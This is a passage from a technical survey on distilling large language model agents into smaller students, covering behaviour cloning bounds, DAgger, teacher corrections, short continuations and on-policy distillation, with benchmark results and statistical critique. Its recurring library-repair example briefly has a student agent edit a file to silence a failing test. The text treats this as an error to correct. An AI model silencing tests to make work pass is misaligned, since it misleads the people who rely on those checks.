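where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the teacher's random choices affect its expected reward. If the teacher picks at random between two equally good repairs, that choice adds nothing to $\sigma^2$. If some of its choices are much worse than others, $\sigma^2$ can be as large as $R^2$. With a single final score, the bound still does not depend on length, but the loss may shrink more slowly: halving it can take four times as many trajectories instead of twice as many.

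The hard case is a stochastic teacher with *dense rewards*, where each turn earns up to one point and $R=T$. The number of trajectories needed to keep the loss below a fixed level, such as one point, can grow with $T^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, even one that can query the teacher during training. The number grows only linearly with $T$ if no single action can change the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount.

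All of these guarantees compare the student with the teacher as recorded, including its bad turns. Recovering the teacher's policy without those mistakes is harder. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies a teacher whose feedback contains random errors, and proves that any method limited to recordings can need exponentially more data as the task gets longer. A central inequality in the proof contains the factor $1/(1-\eta)^{T+2}$, where $\eta$ is the noise rate. Over 50 turns, this factor is about 1.7 at a noise rate of 1% and about 240 at 10%. This is a worst case. Filtering for successful runs may remove some of the noise, but a harmful patch that the teacher later reverts would survive the filter.

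### When the student cannot represent the teacher

A small model that imitates a much larger one may have no setting of its weights that reproduces the larger model's behavior. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example of this *misspecification*. It can also arise when the teacher acts on information the student cannot see, a situation described in *RAIL* (2026). If two situations look identical to the student but call for different actions, the student must treat them alike, however large it is. A language model teacher that has seen the reference solution would create the same problem for a student that has not.

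Some experiments suggest that misspecification, where the student cannot represent the teacher, makes the loss depend on the length of the task. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), the student sees only part of the environment's state. Its loss depended strongly on task length with behaviour cloning, and less so with DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence in similar tasks where the student could represent the teacher. The comparison suggests that the student's inability to represent the teacher matters more than a shortage of demonstrations, although the results come from separate sets of experiments.

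Rohatgi and colleagues formalize this suspicion and prove it. Let OPT be the smallest squared Hellinger distance between the teacher's distribution over trajectories and that of any policy the student can represent. A training method has amplification factor $C$ if, given unlimited data, it produces a policy whose distance from the teacher is at most $C \times \text{OPT}$. They prove that for the log loss, $C$ can grow in proportion to $T$, here the number of tokens, and can even be infinite. If the best available policy gives zero probability to something the teacher does once in a million attempts, its log loss is infinite and training will not select it. This is the most extreme case of the forward KL's penalty for leaving out a teacher action.

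For an agent with a single final score, the effect is smaller than the amplification factor suggests, because the factor multiplies the squared distance, while the unsquared distance bounds the loss of success. If the best possible student is close enough to guarantee a loss of at most 1 percentage point, a factor of 50 weakens that guarantee to about 7 points, since $\sqrt{50}$ is about 7.

The recordings contain enough information to avoid this failure. The $\rho$-estimator achieves a constant factor at any length. It compares each candidate policy with every rival by their probabilities for whole trajectories, and caps the influence of any single trajectory. But searching over all pairs of policies is impractical for a neural network. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that any method that fits the policy one step at a time can have a factor of order $T$, even with complete knowledge of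 the teacher. Their example is artificial, with separate parameters for every step and an exponentially small OPT.

Rohatgi and colleagues study whether another kind of efficient algorithm could do better, as do Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*. Both use a simplified language model that predicts each token from a weighted sum of fixed features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Rohatgi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms whose factor grows more slowly than every fixed power of the length. A factor such as $\sqrt{T}$ remained possible, and Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that achieves it for binary tokens. The algorithm is not limited to fitting one step at a time, because it gives less weight to whole trajectories that would otherwise dominate the training gradient. They also prove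 that no efficient algorithm that returns a model of the same kind can do better for models of every size, unless randomised algorithms can solve all problems in NP efficiently.

| Method | Worst-case factor | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$-estimator, with unlimited computing time | Constant | Information in the data |
| Log loss, if the student never gives a teacher action far too little probability | Order $T$ | Training objective |
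| Any method that fits one step at a time | At least order $T$ | Training objective |
| Best efficient method that returns a model of the same kind (binary linear models) | Order $\sqrt{T}$ | Computation |

### Amplification without covariate shift

An example by Jiang and colleagues shows that this amplification does not require covariate shift. A model with a single parameter $\theta$, between 0 and 1, generates $T$ binary tokens, none of which depends on earlier ones. In a common context, the correct behaviour is to produce fair coin flips, which requires $\theta=0$. In a rare context, with probability $1/T$, the correct output is a string of ones. Even $\theta=1$ gives that string very little probability, but the log loss in this context adds up over all $T$ tokens, enough to outweigh the context's rarity. Training therefore sets $\theta=1$, which biases the coin flips in nearly all attempts.

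The model's earlier outputs have no influence on its later ones, so no early mistake can cause a later one, but the amplification factor still grows in proportion to $T$. The constant is small. In the example, the factor is about 2.5 for 50 tokens and 16 for 500. An agent's trajectory often contains thousands of tokens, so a small student might similarly do worse on common tasks in order to fit a few long recordings that it cannot reproduce anyway. The theorem does not establish that this happens in transformers, but it is a reason to check before attributing every length-related failure to unfamiliar states.

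### A small student and a large teacher

When a student cannot match its teacher, the theory predicts that more recordings will reduce the error from limited data but leave some distance between the two. That distance depends on the student's capacity and the training objective, and the theory does not predict its size for a particular model. A student smaller than its teacher does not necessarily have a loss that grows with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues show that the loss need not depend on length if some available policy is close to the teacher in *chi-squared divergence*, a stricter measure that heavily penalises giving too little probability to the teacher's trajectories. A small model might meet this condition on narrow tasks but not on broad ones.

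A student can also be a large distance from the teacher and still score well. The theorems must hold for every possible way of scoring a trajectory, including one that rewards only the teacher's exact actions. A test suite accepts far more trajectories than that, so a student that repairs the library in its own way can pass every test.

A falling success rate on longer tasks is weak evidence of compounding. With a constant 1% chance of a fatal mistake per turn, success falls from 60.5% at 50 turns to 36.6% at 100, even though no mistake makes another more likely. Detecting compounding requires showing that the error rate rises after a mistake, on tasks of similar difficulty. Evidence from robotics is of limited help because it is about systems with continuous states and actions, where errors can grow exponentially even when the physical system is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data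 Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these systems with discrete settings such as language, where known growth rates are polynomial or zero.

The theorems also leave open how much a small student gains from the teacher's help in states the student reaches itself. Foster and colleagues prove that this help cannot improve the worst-case dependence on task length when the student can represent the teacher and uses the same weights at every turn. But they also construct two-turn tasks in which the teacher's first action is very hard to imitate and the correction on the second turn is easy. A student trained only on recordings needs more trajectories as the first action gets more complex, while a student that can query the teacher after its own mistakes needs only a few attempts. The benefit for a small agent therefore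 depends on whether recovering from its mistakes is easier to learn than avoiding them.

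## Teacher corrections on states the student reaches

Teacher recordings contain few of the states that follow a student's mistakes. The obvious remedy is to let the student act and ask the teacher what it would do in the states the student reaches.

### DAgger

The linear bound for recoverable tasks depends on the student's error rate in the states its own actions lead to. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published a method for lowering that rate, called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds, and round $i$ has four steps:

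1. Run a mixture of teacher and student on a set of tasks. If $\beta_i$ is the teacher's share of the decisions, the mixture is $\mu_i = \beta_i\,\pi_e + (1-\beta_i)\,\pi_{\theta_i}$.
2. In every state the mixture reaches, record the action the teacher would take there, even if the student was in control.
3. Add these pairs of states and teacher actions to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
4. Train the next student on the whole collection with an ordinary supervised loss.

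The teacher's share usually starts at 1, which makes the first round plain behaviour cloning, and then falls toward 0.

Suppose the teacher in the library repair always writes the compatibility wrapper straight away, so its recordings contain no failed patch. The cloned student applies the broad patch, sees the full test suite fail, and edits a second file to silence the failing test. Even with the student in full control, DAgger collects the teacher's choice of action at each turn. The teacher would write the wrapper instead of applying the patch, revert the patch after the tests fail, and revert both changes after the second edit. The environment doesn't execute these actions. They become training targets for the next student, which gives it an example of what to do after a failed patch.

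Keeping the old data matters because each new student reaches different states. A student trained only on the latest round could forget how to act in the earlier ones. It also gives DAgger its guarantee. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the average loss of policy $\pi$ on the states from round $i$. A training procedure has *no regret* if, over $N$ rounds,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_{\theta_i}) \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) + \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0.$$

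Once the teacher's share reaches 0, the left side is the students' average loss on states they reached themselves. At least one student has a loss no higher than this average, so the linear bound applies to that student.

Two things weaken the guarantee for a small language model. The usual no-regret proofs assume a convex loss, but the loss of a neural network is not convex. The minimum on the right side is also taken only over policies the student can represent. If none of them is close to the teacher, more rounds of DAgger will not remove the remaining error.

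### What changes for a language model agent

A teacher's correction can be a single steering angle for a self-driving car, but for a language model agent it is a whole turn of reasoning and commands, which a large model writes after reading the entire history. Requesting a correction at every turn of every attempt therefore takes a lot of compute.

Corrections that are never executed are also hard to evaluate. Lauffer and colleagues point out that in DAgger the teacher contributes one step at a time, so there is no finished work to test. If the teacher completes the task instead, the result can be tested. Ross and Bagnell had already used such a handover in their 2014 method AggreVaTe, in which the student starts an attempt and the teacher finishes it. AggreVaTe used the completed attempt's score to judge the action at the handover, whereas the versions for language models train directly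 on the teacher's turns.

The table shows how the main procedures would treat the library repair if the student has seen its patch fail by the end of turn 3.

| Procedure | Turns 1–3 | Turn 4 onward | Training targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Teacher | Teacher | Every turn |
| DAgger, student in control | Student | Student | The teacher's answer at every turn, never executed |
| Turn-level mixing | Either, at random | Either, at random | The teacher's answer at every turn, executed on its own turns |
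| Teacher completion | Student | Teacher, to the end | Turn 4 onward, in Lauffer and colleagues' version |
| Short continuation | Student | Teacher, for a few turns | Those few turns |

### Letting the teacher finish

Lauffer and colleagues call their version of teacher completion *on-policy expert corrections*. Before each attempt, they draw a random turn between 0 and 30. The student works until that turn, and then the teacher takes over in the same sandbox. The harness converts the history into the teacher's prompt and tool-call format without indicating that another model wrote it. The researchers discard attempts if the student submits before the handover, the unit tests fail, or there are long repetitive stretches. They compute the loss only on the teacher's turns.

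In one of these attempts, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug in a configuration checker before the teacher took over, found the bug, wrote and tested a patch, and solved the task. In the library repair, the teacher would read the student's explanation of its patch and the failing tests, revert the patch, write the wrapper and submit. The student's turns would remain in the context, so the new student would learn how to recover from those particular mistakes.

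The larger student in the experiment was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that the researchers had already fine-tuned on 2,000 trajectories from the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared several kinds of additional data:

| Additional training data | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full demonstrations | 39.0% |
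| 961 corrections and 2,000 full demonstrations | 40.0% |
| Corrections with the student's turns also in the loss | 31.8% |

The best mixture contained almost as many trajectories as the run with demonstrations alone, so the amount of data does not explain its 4-point advantage (20 of the benchmark's 500 tasks). If the two agents' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points. The true standard error is probably smaller because both agents attempted the same tasks, but neither figure includes variation between training runs.

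Including the student's turns in the loss removed almost the whole gain. Success filtering probably makes this worse, because a trajectory containing the student's mistakes can still pass its tests if the teacher corrects them. The broad patch in the library repair would then count as part of a successful attempt, and training would make it more likely. The 32-billion-parameter student also got much worse when the researchers trained it on its own successful attempts, with no teacher turns. A 7-billion-parameter student with a weaker teacher rose from 13.3% to 17% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems, whether or not the loss included its own turns.

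Lauffer and colleagues' best result is slightly below the published score of SWE-smith-LM-32B, the larger of the two earlier models whose distance from the teacher they measured. That published score is 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but the same model scored 36.4% when they ran it in their own setup. The rerun is the fairer comparison because the harness and evaluation were the same, and by that comparison the gain from corrections is 3.6 points.

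The corrections helped the agent solve more tasks, but apparently not by reducing loops more than ordinary demonstrations did. Among attempts without a submitted patch, the share that ended in loops fell from 58% for the original student to 53.7% after training on the best mixture, and to 50.0% after training on demonstrations alone. The share of attempts with no submission was about the same for both trained models, at 18.1% with the mixture and 17.6% with demonstrations alone. The failure analysis therefore gives little sign that the corrections worked by teaching recovery, which we would expect to reduce loops.

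The experiment on the timing of the handover is also inconclusive. The researchers trained on three sets of 372 corrections, with 372 demonstrations added to each set. Handovers at turns 0–6 gave 31.0%, those at turns 7–15 gave 32.4%, and those at turns 16–30 gave 32.6%. They conclude that later handovers help more, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only eight tasks, and all three are close to the original student's 31.2%.

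Success filtering also tends to remove from the data the states in which the student most needs help. The teacher was known to be able to solve all the training tasks, but only 62.3% of the attempts that began with the student passed. Some of the failures may be due to chance, but others probably came from starts that were hard to rescue. If the student produces two kinds of start equally often, and the teacher can rescue one kind 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the filtered data will contain nine times as many examples of the first kind.

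### Mixing turn by turn

Li and colleagues stay closer to DAgger. At each turn of an attempt, the environment executes either the teacher's action or the student's, chosen at random. The teacher supplies a training target either way. In the library repair, the student might apply the broad patch on turn 2, and the teacher might run the full tests on turn 3. If the student then tries another patch on turn 4, the teacher may revert both patches on turn 5. The training targets for turns 2 and 4 are what the teacher would have done instead.

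The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. Training took five rounds, each with attempts at 512 repair tasks. The teacher took 100% of the turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three, so the student took only 28% on average. Even in the last round, the chance that the student controlled three given turns in a row was $0.4^3$, or 6.4%. The method mostly exposed the student to states soon after a mistake, with the teacher likely to take over within a few turns, and much less to the long stretches of drift it would face when working alone.

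It also differs from DAgger by training on each new batch instead of all the data collected so far. The researchers kept every attempt with a valid submission, whether or not it passed the tests.

They compared turn-level mixing with several other methods on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One was on-policy distillation, in which the student acts alone and is trained on the teacher's token probabilities. Another was their own version of teacher completion, in which the student acts for a random number of turns and the teacher finishes the task. Unlike in Lauffer and colleagues' version, the teacher also supplies targets for the student's turns.

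| | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| SFT on successful demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Teacher completion | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-level mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

With 466 tasks and a success rate $p$ of about 25%, the standard error of a single score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{466}} \approx 2.0 \text{ percentage points}.$$

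The standard error of a difference between two independent scores is about 2.8 points. Turn-level mixing beats on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger, which could easily be due to chance. Its advantage over teacher completion could be too. For the larger student, its 6.4-point advantage over SFT is a little more than two standard errors.

These estimates are probably too cautious because all the agents attempted the same tasks. The 3.9-point difference amounts to 18 tasks. If the two agents had different outcomes on only 80 tasks, with mixing ahead by 49 to 31, the standard error of the difference would be 1.9 points, about half the difference. The paper does not report how many tasks the agents differed on. The methods rank in the same order for both students, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

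The comparison with SFT has a bigger problem, which is that the data differed in more than the choice of states. The SFT students learned from 684 successful demonstrations, while mixing produced up to 2,560 attempts, which did not have to succeed. Li and colleagues also compared the methods with equal numbers of training samples, using the 4-billion-parameter student and a fixed subset of 100 benchmark tasks. Mixing eventually reached 26%, while SFT peaked at 20% and ended at 19%. This supports the claim that the states matter, although the standard error of each score is about 4 points.

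### Whether the student stayed closer to the teacher

Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices diverged from the teacher's in states that the student reached alone. They had the student attempt each of 100 tasks once and averaged the reverse KL divergence over tokens. With SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training and then rose to about 0.126. With turn-level mixing and teacher completion, it stayed close to 0.10 after the initial fall, about 20% below SFT's final value. With on-policy distillation, it fell more slowly and was still near 0.126 after about 3,000 samples.

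The researchers interpret the rise under SFT as covariate shift, but overfitting could produce the same curve. In the HotpotQA experiments of *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, 10 of 11 runs had their lowest loss on held-out teacher demonstrations after the first pass through the data, and the loss then rose. So students can get worse at predicting the teacher even in the teacher's own states. Measuring the divergence in both the teacher's and the student's states would help distinguish the two explanations.

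In the HotpotQA runs, the agents' success rate kept improving after the held-out loss had started to rise. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss would have lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 points. The lower divergence after mixing is therefore weak evidence that the agent is better, and is also compatible with mode collapse.

The types of failure are easier to interpret when Li and colleagues' percentages are converted into numbers of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 assigned one main cause to each failure. For the 4-billion-parameter student, the approximate counts are:

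| Outcome | SFT | On-policy distillation | Turn-level mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 107 | 109 | 127 |
| Wrong solution | 194 | 221 | 212 |
| Edited the wrong file | 83 | 67 | 65 |
| Syntax or runtime error | 71 | 62 | 52 |
| No submission | 11 | 7 | 10 |

Mixing led to fewer broken patches and fewer edits to the wrong file than SFT, but more patches that ran without fixing the problem. This fits the idea that corrections help an agent notice and repair obvious errors. Li and colleagues also highlight that loops made up 44.3% of on-policy distillation's attempts without a submission, against 22.7% for mixing. But there were only about seven and ten such attempts, respectively, so the difference comes from one or two tasks.

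### How many teacher turns to buy

With teacher completion, one correction can take dozens of turns. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, which first appeared in July 2026, tests whether a few turns are enough. The researchers train an initial student on full demonstrations, let it attempt the training tasks, pick a random turn in each attempt, and have the teacher continue from there for at most $K$ turns. They keep every continuation, successful or not. Finally, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the demonstrations and continuations together.

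They compare this with more demonstrations and with two filtered alternatives. One lets the teacher finish and keeps only successful continuations. The other does the same, but only on tasks the student failed on its own.

On HotpotQA, a 3-billion-parameter student was trained on 1,000 questions with a 235-billion-parameter teacher. The student's best checkpoint answered 52.1% of 3,000 held-out questions correctly with one demonstration per training question, and 53.9% with four. Replacing three of the four demonstrations with single-turn teacher continuations gave 54.5%, so three teacher turns worked at least as well as three complete demonstrations. The additional teacher calls cost $0.67 in total, assuming a discount for text the teacher had already processed.

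Longer continuations brought no visible benefit there. Limits of two, three and five turns gave 54.1%, 54.3% and 54.5%, and five turns is the maximum for the whole task. Keeping only successful continuations gave between 54.2% and 54.4%, depending on how many of the teacher's turns the researchers trained on, and restricting continuations to failed tasks gave between 53.3% and 54.3%. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 points either way, so these figures do not establish that any kind of continuation is better than another. Short, unfiltered continuations are preferable because they take fewer resources to produce.

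Filtering saves training time but not teacher time. The teacher has to finish each continuation to show whether it succeeds, even if the student will train on only its first turn. Rejected continuations also take as much teacher time to generate as accepted ones.

In ALFWorld, the study's first version compared teacher continuations limited to one turn, limited to five turns and without a limit, using 64, 128 or 256 training tasks. The five-turn limit gave the best result for every number of tasks, beating full continuations, which used more teacher tokens. Filtering did not consistently improve accuracy enough to be worthwhile. With 64 tasks, the filter that kept only successful rescues of failed attempts left no data.

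A separate ALFWorld run shows the savings more clearly. The researchers collected 384 continuations of up to three turns in 311 seconds of GPU time, while 64 full demonstrations took 356 seconds. The final student, with 600 million parameters, succeeded on 82.7% of tasks in familiar rooms and 77.2% in new ones, compared with 69.8% and 71.5% for the initial student. However, the final student also trained on 128 demonstrations and the initial one on only 64, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the corrections alone.

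The terminal experiments used an 8-billion-parameter student and a development set of 70 tasks, with three attempts at each. The full corpus contained 15,209 demonstrations.

| Demonstrations (share of corpus) | Continuations (share of corpus) | Limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | – | 11.4% |
| 100% | None | – | 13.2% |
| 5% | 5% | One turn | 11.3% |
| 5% | 5% | Three turns | 19.1% |
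| 2% | 2% | Three turns | 16.1% |
| 2% | 2% | None | 18.0% |

The student trained on three-turn continuations did better than both the student trained on the whole corpus and a student trained on the whole corpus and then with reinforcement learning, which scored 16.7%. The saving in demonstrations is somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because the initial student that produced the states had trained on 10% of the corpus. Counting those demonstrations, the method still used only about a tenth of the total. The 5.9-point advantage over the full corpus corresponds to 12 more successes in 210 attempts, with a standard error of about 3.6 points if the attempts were independent. The training tasks have no automatic check for success, so there are no filtered results on this test bed, but short unfiltered continuations can be used without such a check.

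### Why one turn can be too few and a full continuation too many

In the file-listing task, the teacher's first turn replaced the command that had left an unwanted "./" in the output. Its second turn checked the file and declared the task complete, and its third confirmed this because the harness asks for completion twice. A one-turn limit would have discarded the check and the confirmation.

The student might learn how to finish from ordinary demonstrations, but the histories in those demonstrations contain no earlier mistake. Similarly, in the library repair, the teacher's first turn might only revert the patch. If the student never saw the next turn, it would learn to undo its work but have no example of what to try instead. On HotpotQA, attempts are short, so one new search or one answer may be most of the remaining work. This would explain why a single turn worked there and not in the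 terminal, although the researchers did not test the explanation.

The drawback of long continuations comes from the mix of states they produce. If the teacher contributes $m$ turns per handover on average, the states in the correction data have the distribution

$$d' = \frac{1}{m}\,d_{\text{student}} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big)\,d_{\text{continued}},$$

where $d_{\text{student}}$ covers the states at the handover and $d_{\text{continued}}$ those after at least one teacher action. With one turn, the student's own actions have produced every state in the data. With three turns, this is true of a third of them, and with 30 turns, of about 3%. A budget of 3,000 teacher turns buys corrections in 3,000 student states at one turn each, 1,000 at three turns, or 100 at 30 turns. The later turns of a long continuation also depend on a series of teacher actions that the student would be unlikely to reproduce.

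Later teacher turns in a continuation still have some value because the history contains the student's mistakes, so a fixed limit of three turns is a poor general rule. In the terminal experiments, full continuations scored about 2 points higher than the same number of three-turn continuations, both in the mixtures at the bottom of the table and in runs without demonstrations (16.7% versus 14.7%). However, the full continuations used more teacher turns, and the difference amounts to only about four attempts.

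Counting only the tokens the teacher writes also understates the cost of short continuations, because the teacher has to read the student's history before each one. In the ALFWorld run with 384 continuations, this reading made up 1.61 million of the 2.06 million tokens the teacher processed. Reading is much faster than writing, and providers often charge less for repeated text, but reading could still be a large part of the cost on long software tasks.

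Corrections also work better as a supplement to demonstrations than as a replacement. In ALFWorld, the best share of tasks for corrections was about 90%, 50% and 90% at three teacher budgets. Using all tasks for corrections was worse each time, probably because a student without demonstrations reaches states not worth correcting.

### Where the teacher should step in

Handing over at a random turn can heavily favour some tasks. Lauffer and colleagues draw the turn in advance and discard the attempt if the student finishes before reaching it, so longer attempts are more likely to be kept. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* gives the example of two equally common tasks on which the student takes 2 and 100 turns. If every turn is equally likely to be chosen, the longer task supplies 98% of the corrected states. Lauffer and colleagues' limit of 30 turns would reduce this to about 94%, but it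 also rules out handovers after turn 30, when their measurements show the student still moving away from the teacher.

Choosing a turn only after the student has finished gives each attempt equal weight, but the environment must then return to an earlier state. The same study describes a way to avoid some of this work. Draw a turn in advance from 1 to an upper limit $T_0$, and hand over immediately if the student gets that far. If it finishes earlier, after $T$ turns, pick one of those turns at random and restore the environment. The probability of choosing any given turn is then

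$$\frac{1}{T_0}+\frac{T_0-T}{T_0}\cdot\frac{1}{T}=\frac{1}{T},$$

exactly as if the choice had always come afterward.

The teacher can also choose which turn to correct, as in LEAP (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025), which looks only at failed attempts and trains on one corrected turn at a time. LEAP's teacher also sees information hidden from the student. In a household task, for example, it might know which drawer contains the potato. This can make its corrections more accurate, but "open the third drawer" is a poor target for a student that can't know why. A more useful correction would be to search the drawers in order, which the student can repeat in another room.

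When every intermediate result has a score, developers can send the teacher the student's worst work. *LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for testbenches, programs that feed inputs to a simulated chip design to check how much of it they exercise. The student writes several drafts, the simulator measures each one's coverage, and the teacher revises the lowest-scoring draft. The researchers keep the revision that improves coverage most. The 4-billion-parameter student reached a pass rate of 69.2%, compared with 63.9% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher.

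A student can surpass its teacher in this way because the simulator selects the best of the teacher's revisions and later stages of training can also use the student's own successful revisions. However, the setting is unusually favourable to corrections. Zhang and colleagues give the model only the latest draft and the simulator's report, so one teacher turn is a complete repair and its effect can be measured immediately. In software repair, by contrast, reverting a bad patch may be the right move even though the tests it had fixed will fail again.

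## On-policy distillation and its limits over many turns

The correction methods above train the student to copy turns that the teacher writes. In *on-policy distillation*, the student instead attempts the task alone, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. Training raises the student's probability for tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it for the others.

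### Scoring the student's own tokens

Let $c_i$ be all the text before the $i$-th token that the student writes, including the output of earlier commands. The usual objective is the reverse KL divergence, summed over the student's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_i)\,\|\,\pi_e(\cdot \mid c_i)\big)\Big].$$

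The exact divergence requires both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. A cheaper version, which Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *ATOD*, use, needs only the token $y_i$ that the student wrote. That token gets the reward

$$r_i = \log \pi_e(y_i \mid c_i) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid c_i),$$

whose average over the student's choices is the negative of the reverse KL. Suppose the student in the library repair starts its broad patch with a token to which it gives a probability of 0.6 and the teacher only 0.03. The reward is $\log 0.05$, or about −3, so training makes that token less likely.

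DAgger would instead have the teacher write its own action in this state, such as the compatibility wrapper, and train the student to copy it. This is SFT on the student's states, so it minimises the forward KL. With the sampled reward, a student that never samples the wrapper gets no example of one, and training can only free up probability for it by lowering the probability of the patch. But the sampled reward scores every token the student writes, and the teacher only has to compute probabilities for those tokens, without generating any.

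The reward depends on the probability the teacher assigns to the student's text. Developers can compute that probability for a teacher they run themselves, but not for a commercial model that returns only text. The method is simplest when the student and teacher split text into the same tokens, and the agent experiments below all use students and teachers from the Qwen family.

The training gradient usually ignores the effect of an action on later states. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, note that this biases the gradient but makes it much less noisy. The student therefore learns to act like the teacher in whatever states it reaches, but an action at turn 3 gets no credit for preventing a problem at turn 20.

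On-policy distillation can work well for agents. Tan and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter teacher to train a 600-million-parameter student on ALFWorld, and the student's success rate rose from 0.8% to 76.6%, the same as the teacher's. The same student reached only 30.5% with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

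### Rising teacher perplexity

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found a weakness in longer tasks. For each turn, they computed the teacher's *perplexity* on the student's $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_e(y_i \mid c_i)\Big).$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the teacher predicted the student's tokens as well, on average, as one can predict a random pick from four equally likely options. Perplexity was higher at later turns and fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200. The researchers conclude that small early errors lead the student into histories that are unfamiliar to the teacher, so the teacher's scores are least reliable where the student most needs them.

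Perplexity alone does not establish this. On average, its logarithm is the sum of two quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[-\log \pi_e(y \mid c)\big] = H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,\pi_e(\cdot \mid c)\big).$$

High perplexity can mean that the teacher correctly assigns low probability to a bad command, which is useful feedback, or that the student's choices have become more random. Tan and colleagues found that on later turns the gap between the two models' log-probabilities was smaller, while the student's uncertainty stayed high. If the student's entropy rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the divergence between the models falls from 0.4 to 0.2, perplexity rises from 2.0 to 2.7 even though the models' distributions are closer.

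### Why a teacher can be a poor guide

A strong agent rarely opens the same file five times in a row, so it has rarely had to act after such a history. Language models also tend to continue patterns in their context, so a history full of repeated commands makes another repeat more likely. Smaller disagreement between teacher and student on late turns may therefore be a bad sign.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TurnOPD*, put this into a simple model. Suppose the context forces a share $\lambda$ of the next-token probability, in the same way for both models, and they differ only in the rest, $p_\theta$ and $p_e$. Then

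$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_e) \;\le\; (1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_e).$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, the measured divergence is at most a tenth of the disagreement in the part that is still open. A small divergence could mean that the student has learned from the teacher, or that both models would continue the same loop. In ALFWorld, divergence on late turns was lower in failed attempts than in successful ones, the opposite of what we would expect if divergence measured the need for correction. In a search task, divergence was higher in failed attempts, but the difference shrank on later turns.

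*State-OPD* (2026) tests whether a student's earlier reasoning misleads the teacher. The researchers replayed a student's actions in ALFWorld up to some turn, then had a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish the task. The teacher saw either the full history or only the actions and observations, without the student's reasoning. With a 4-billion-parameter student, removing the reasoning made almost no difference when the teacher took over in the first ten turns. When it took over at turns 21–30, removing the reasoning raised its success rate from about 10% to 30%. The 95% confidence interval for this gain is wide (5 to 37 points) because the test used only 32 starting states. With a 600-million-parameter student, the gain was 12 to 14 points regardless of when the teacher took over.

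Removing the reasoning also made the divergence rise over successive turns, whereas it fell with the full history. Part of the apparent agreement on late turns therefore comes from the teacher following the student's reasoning. The same effect could distort the divergence that Li, Qiang and colleagues measured for their repair agents in the states the student reached.

The teacher's own training probably matters too. Tan and colleagues used a teacher that had learned its tasks through reinforcement learning, which gives a model plenty of experience with its own failed attempts. Li, Zheng and colleagues used a teacher without such training. It solved 44% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms, and their 600-million-parameter student reached only 19% with plain distillation. The two studies also differ in their turn limits and training setups, so the contrast is only suggestive.

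### Fading out the teacher's turns

The remedy that Li, Zheng and colleagues propose, Guided-OPD, keeps early attempts close to the teacher's usual states. The teacher writes each turn with probability $\beta$, and the student writes it otherwise. If $\xi$ is the completed fraction of the fade-out, which takes up the first 80% of training, then

$$\beta = \frac{1+\cos(\pi\xi)}{2}.$$

During the fade-out, the share of turns the teacher writes falls from 100% to 85% a quarter of the way through, 50% at the midpoint and 0% at the end. After that, training is plain on-policy distillation. In the turn-level mixing described earlier, the teacher's share never fell below 60%, so the student always trained with the teacher writing some of the turns.

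Guided-OPD uses the forward KL on the teacher's turns and the reverse KL on the student's. If the teacher writes the compatibility wrapper, the forward KL trains the student to write it too, even if the student would never have tried it. The reverse KL would give the wrapper little weight. On the student's turns, the reverse KL mainly corrects what the student does.

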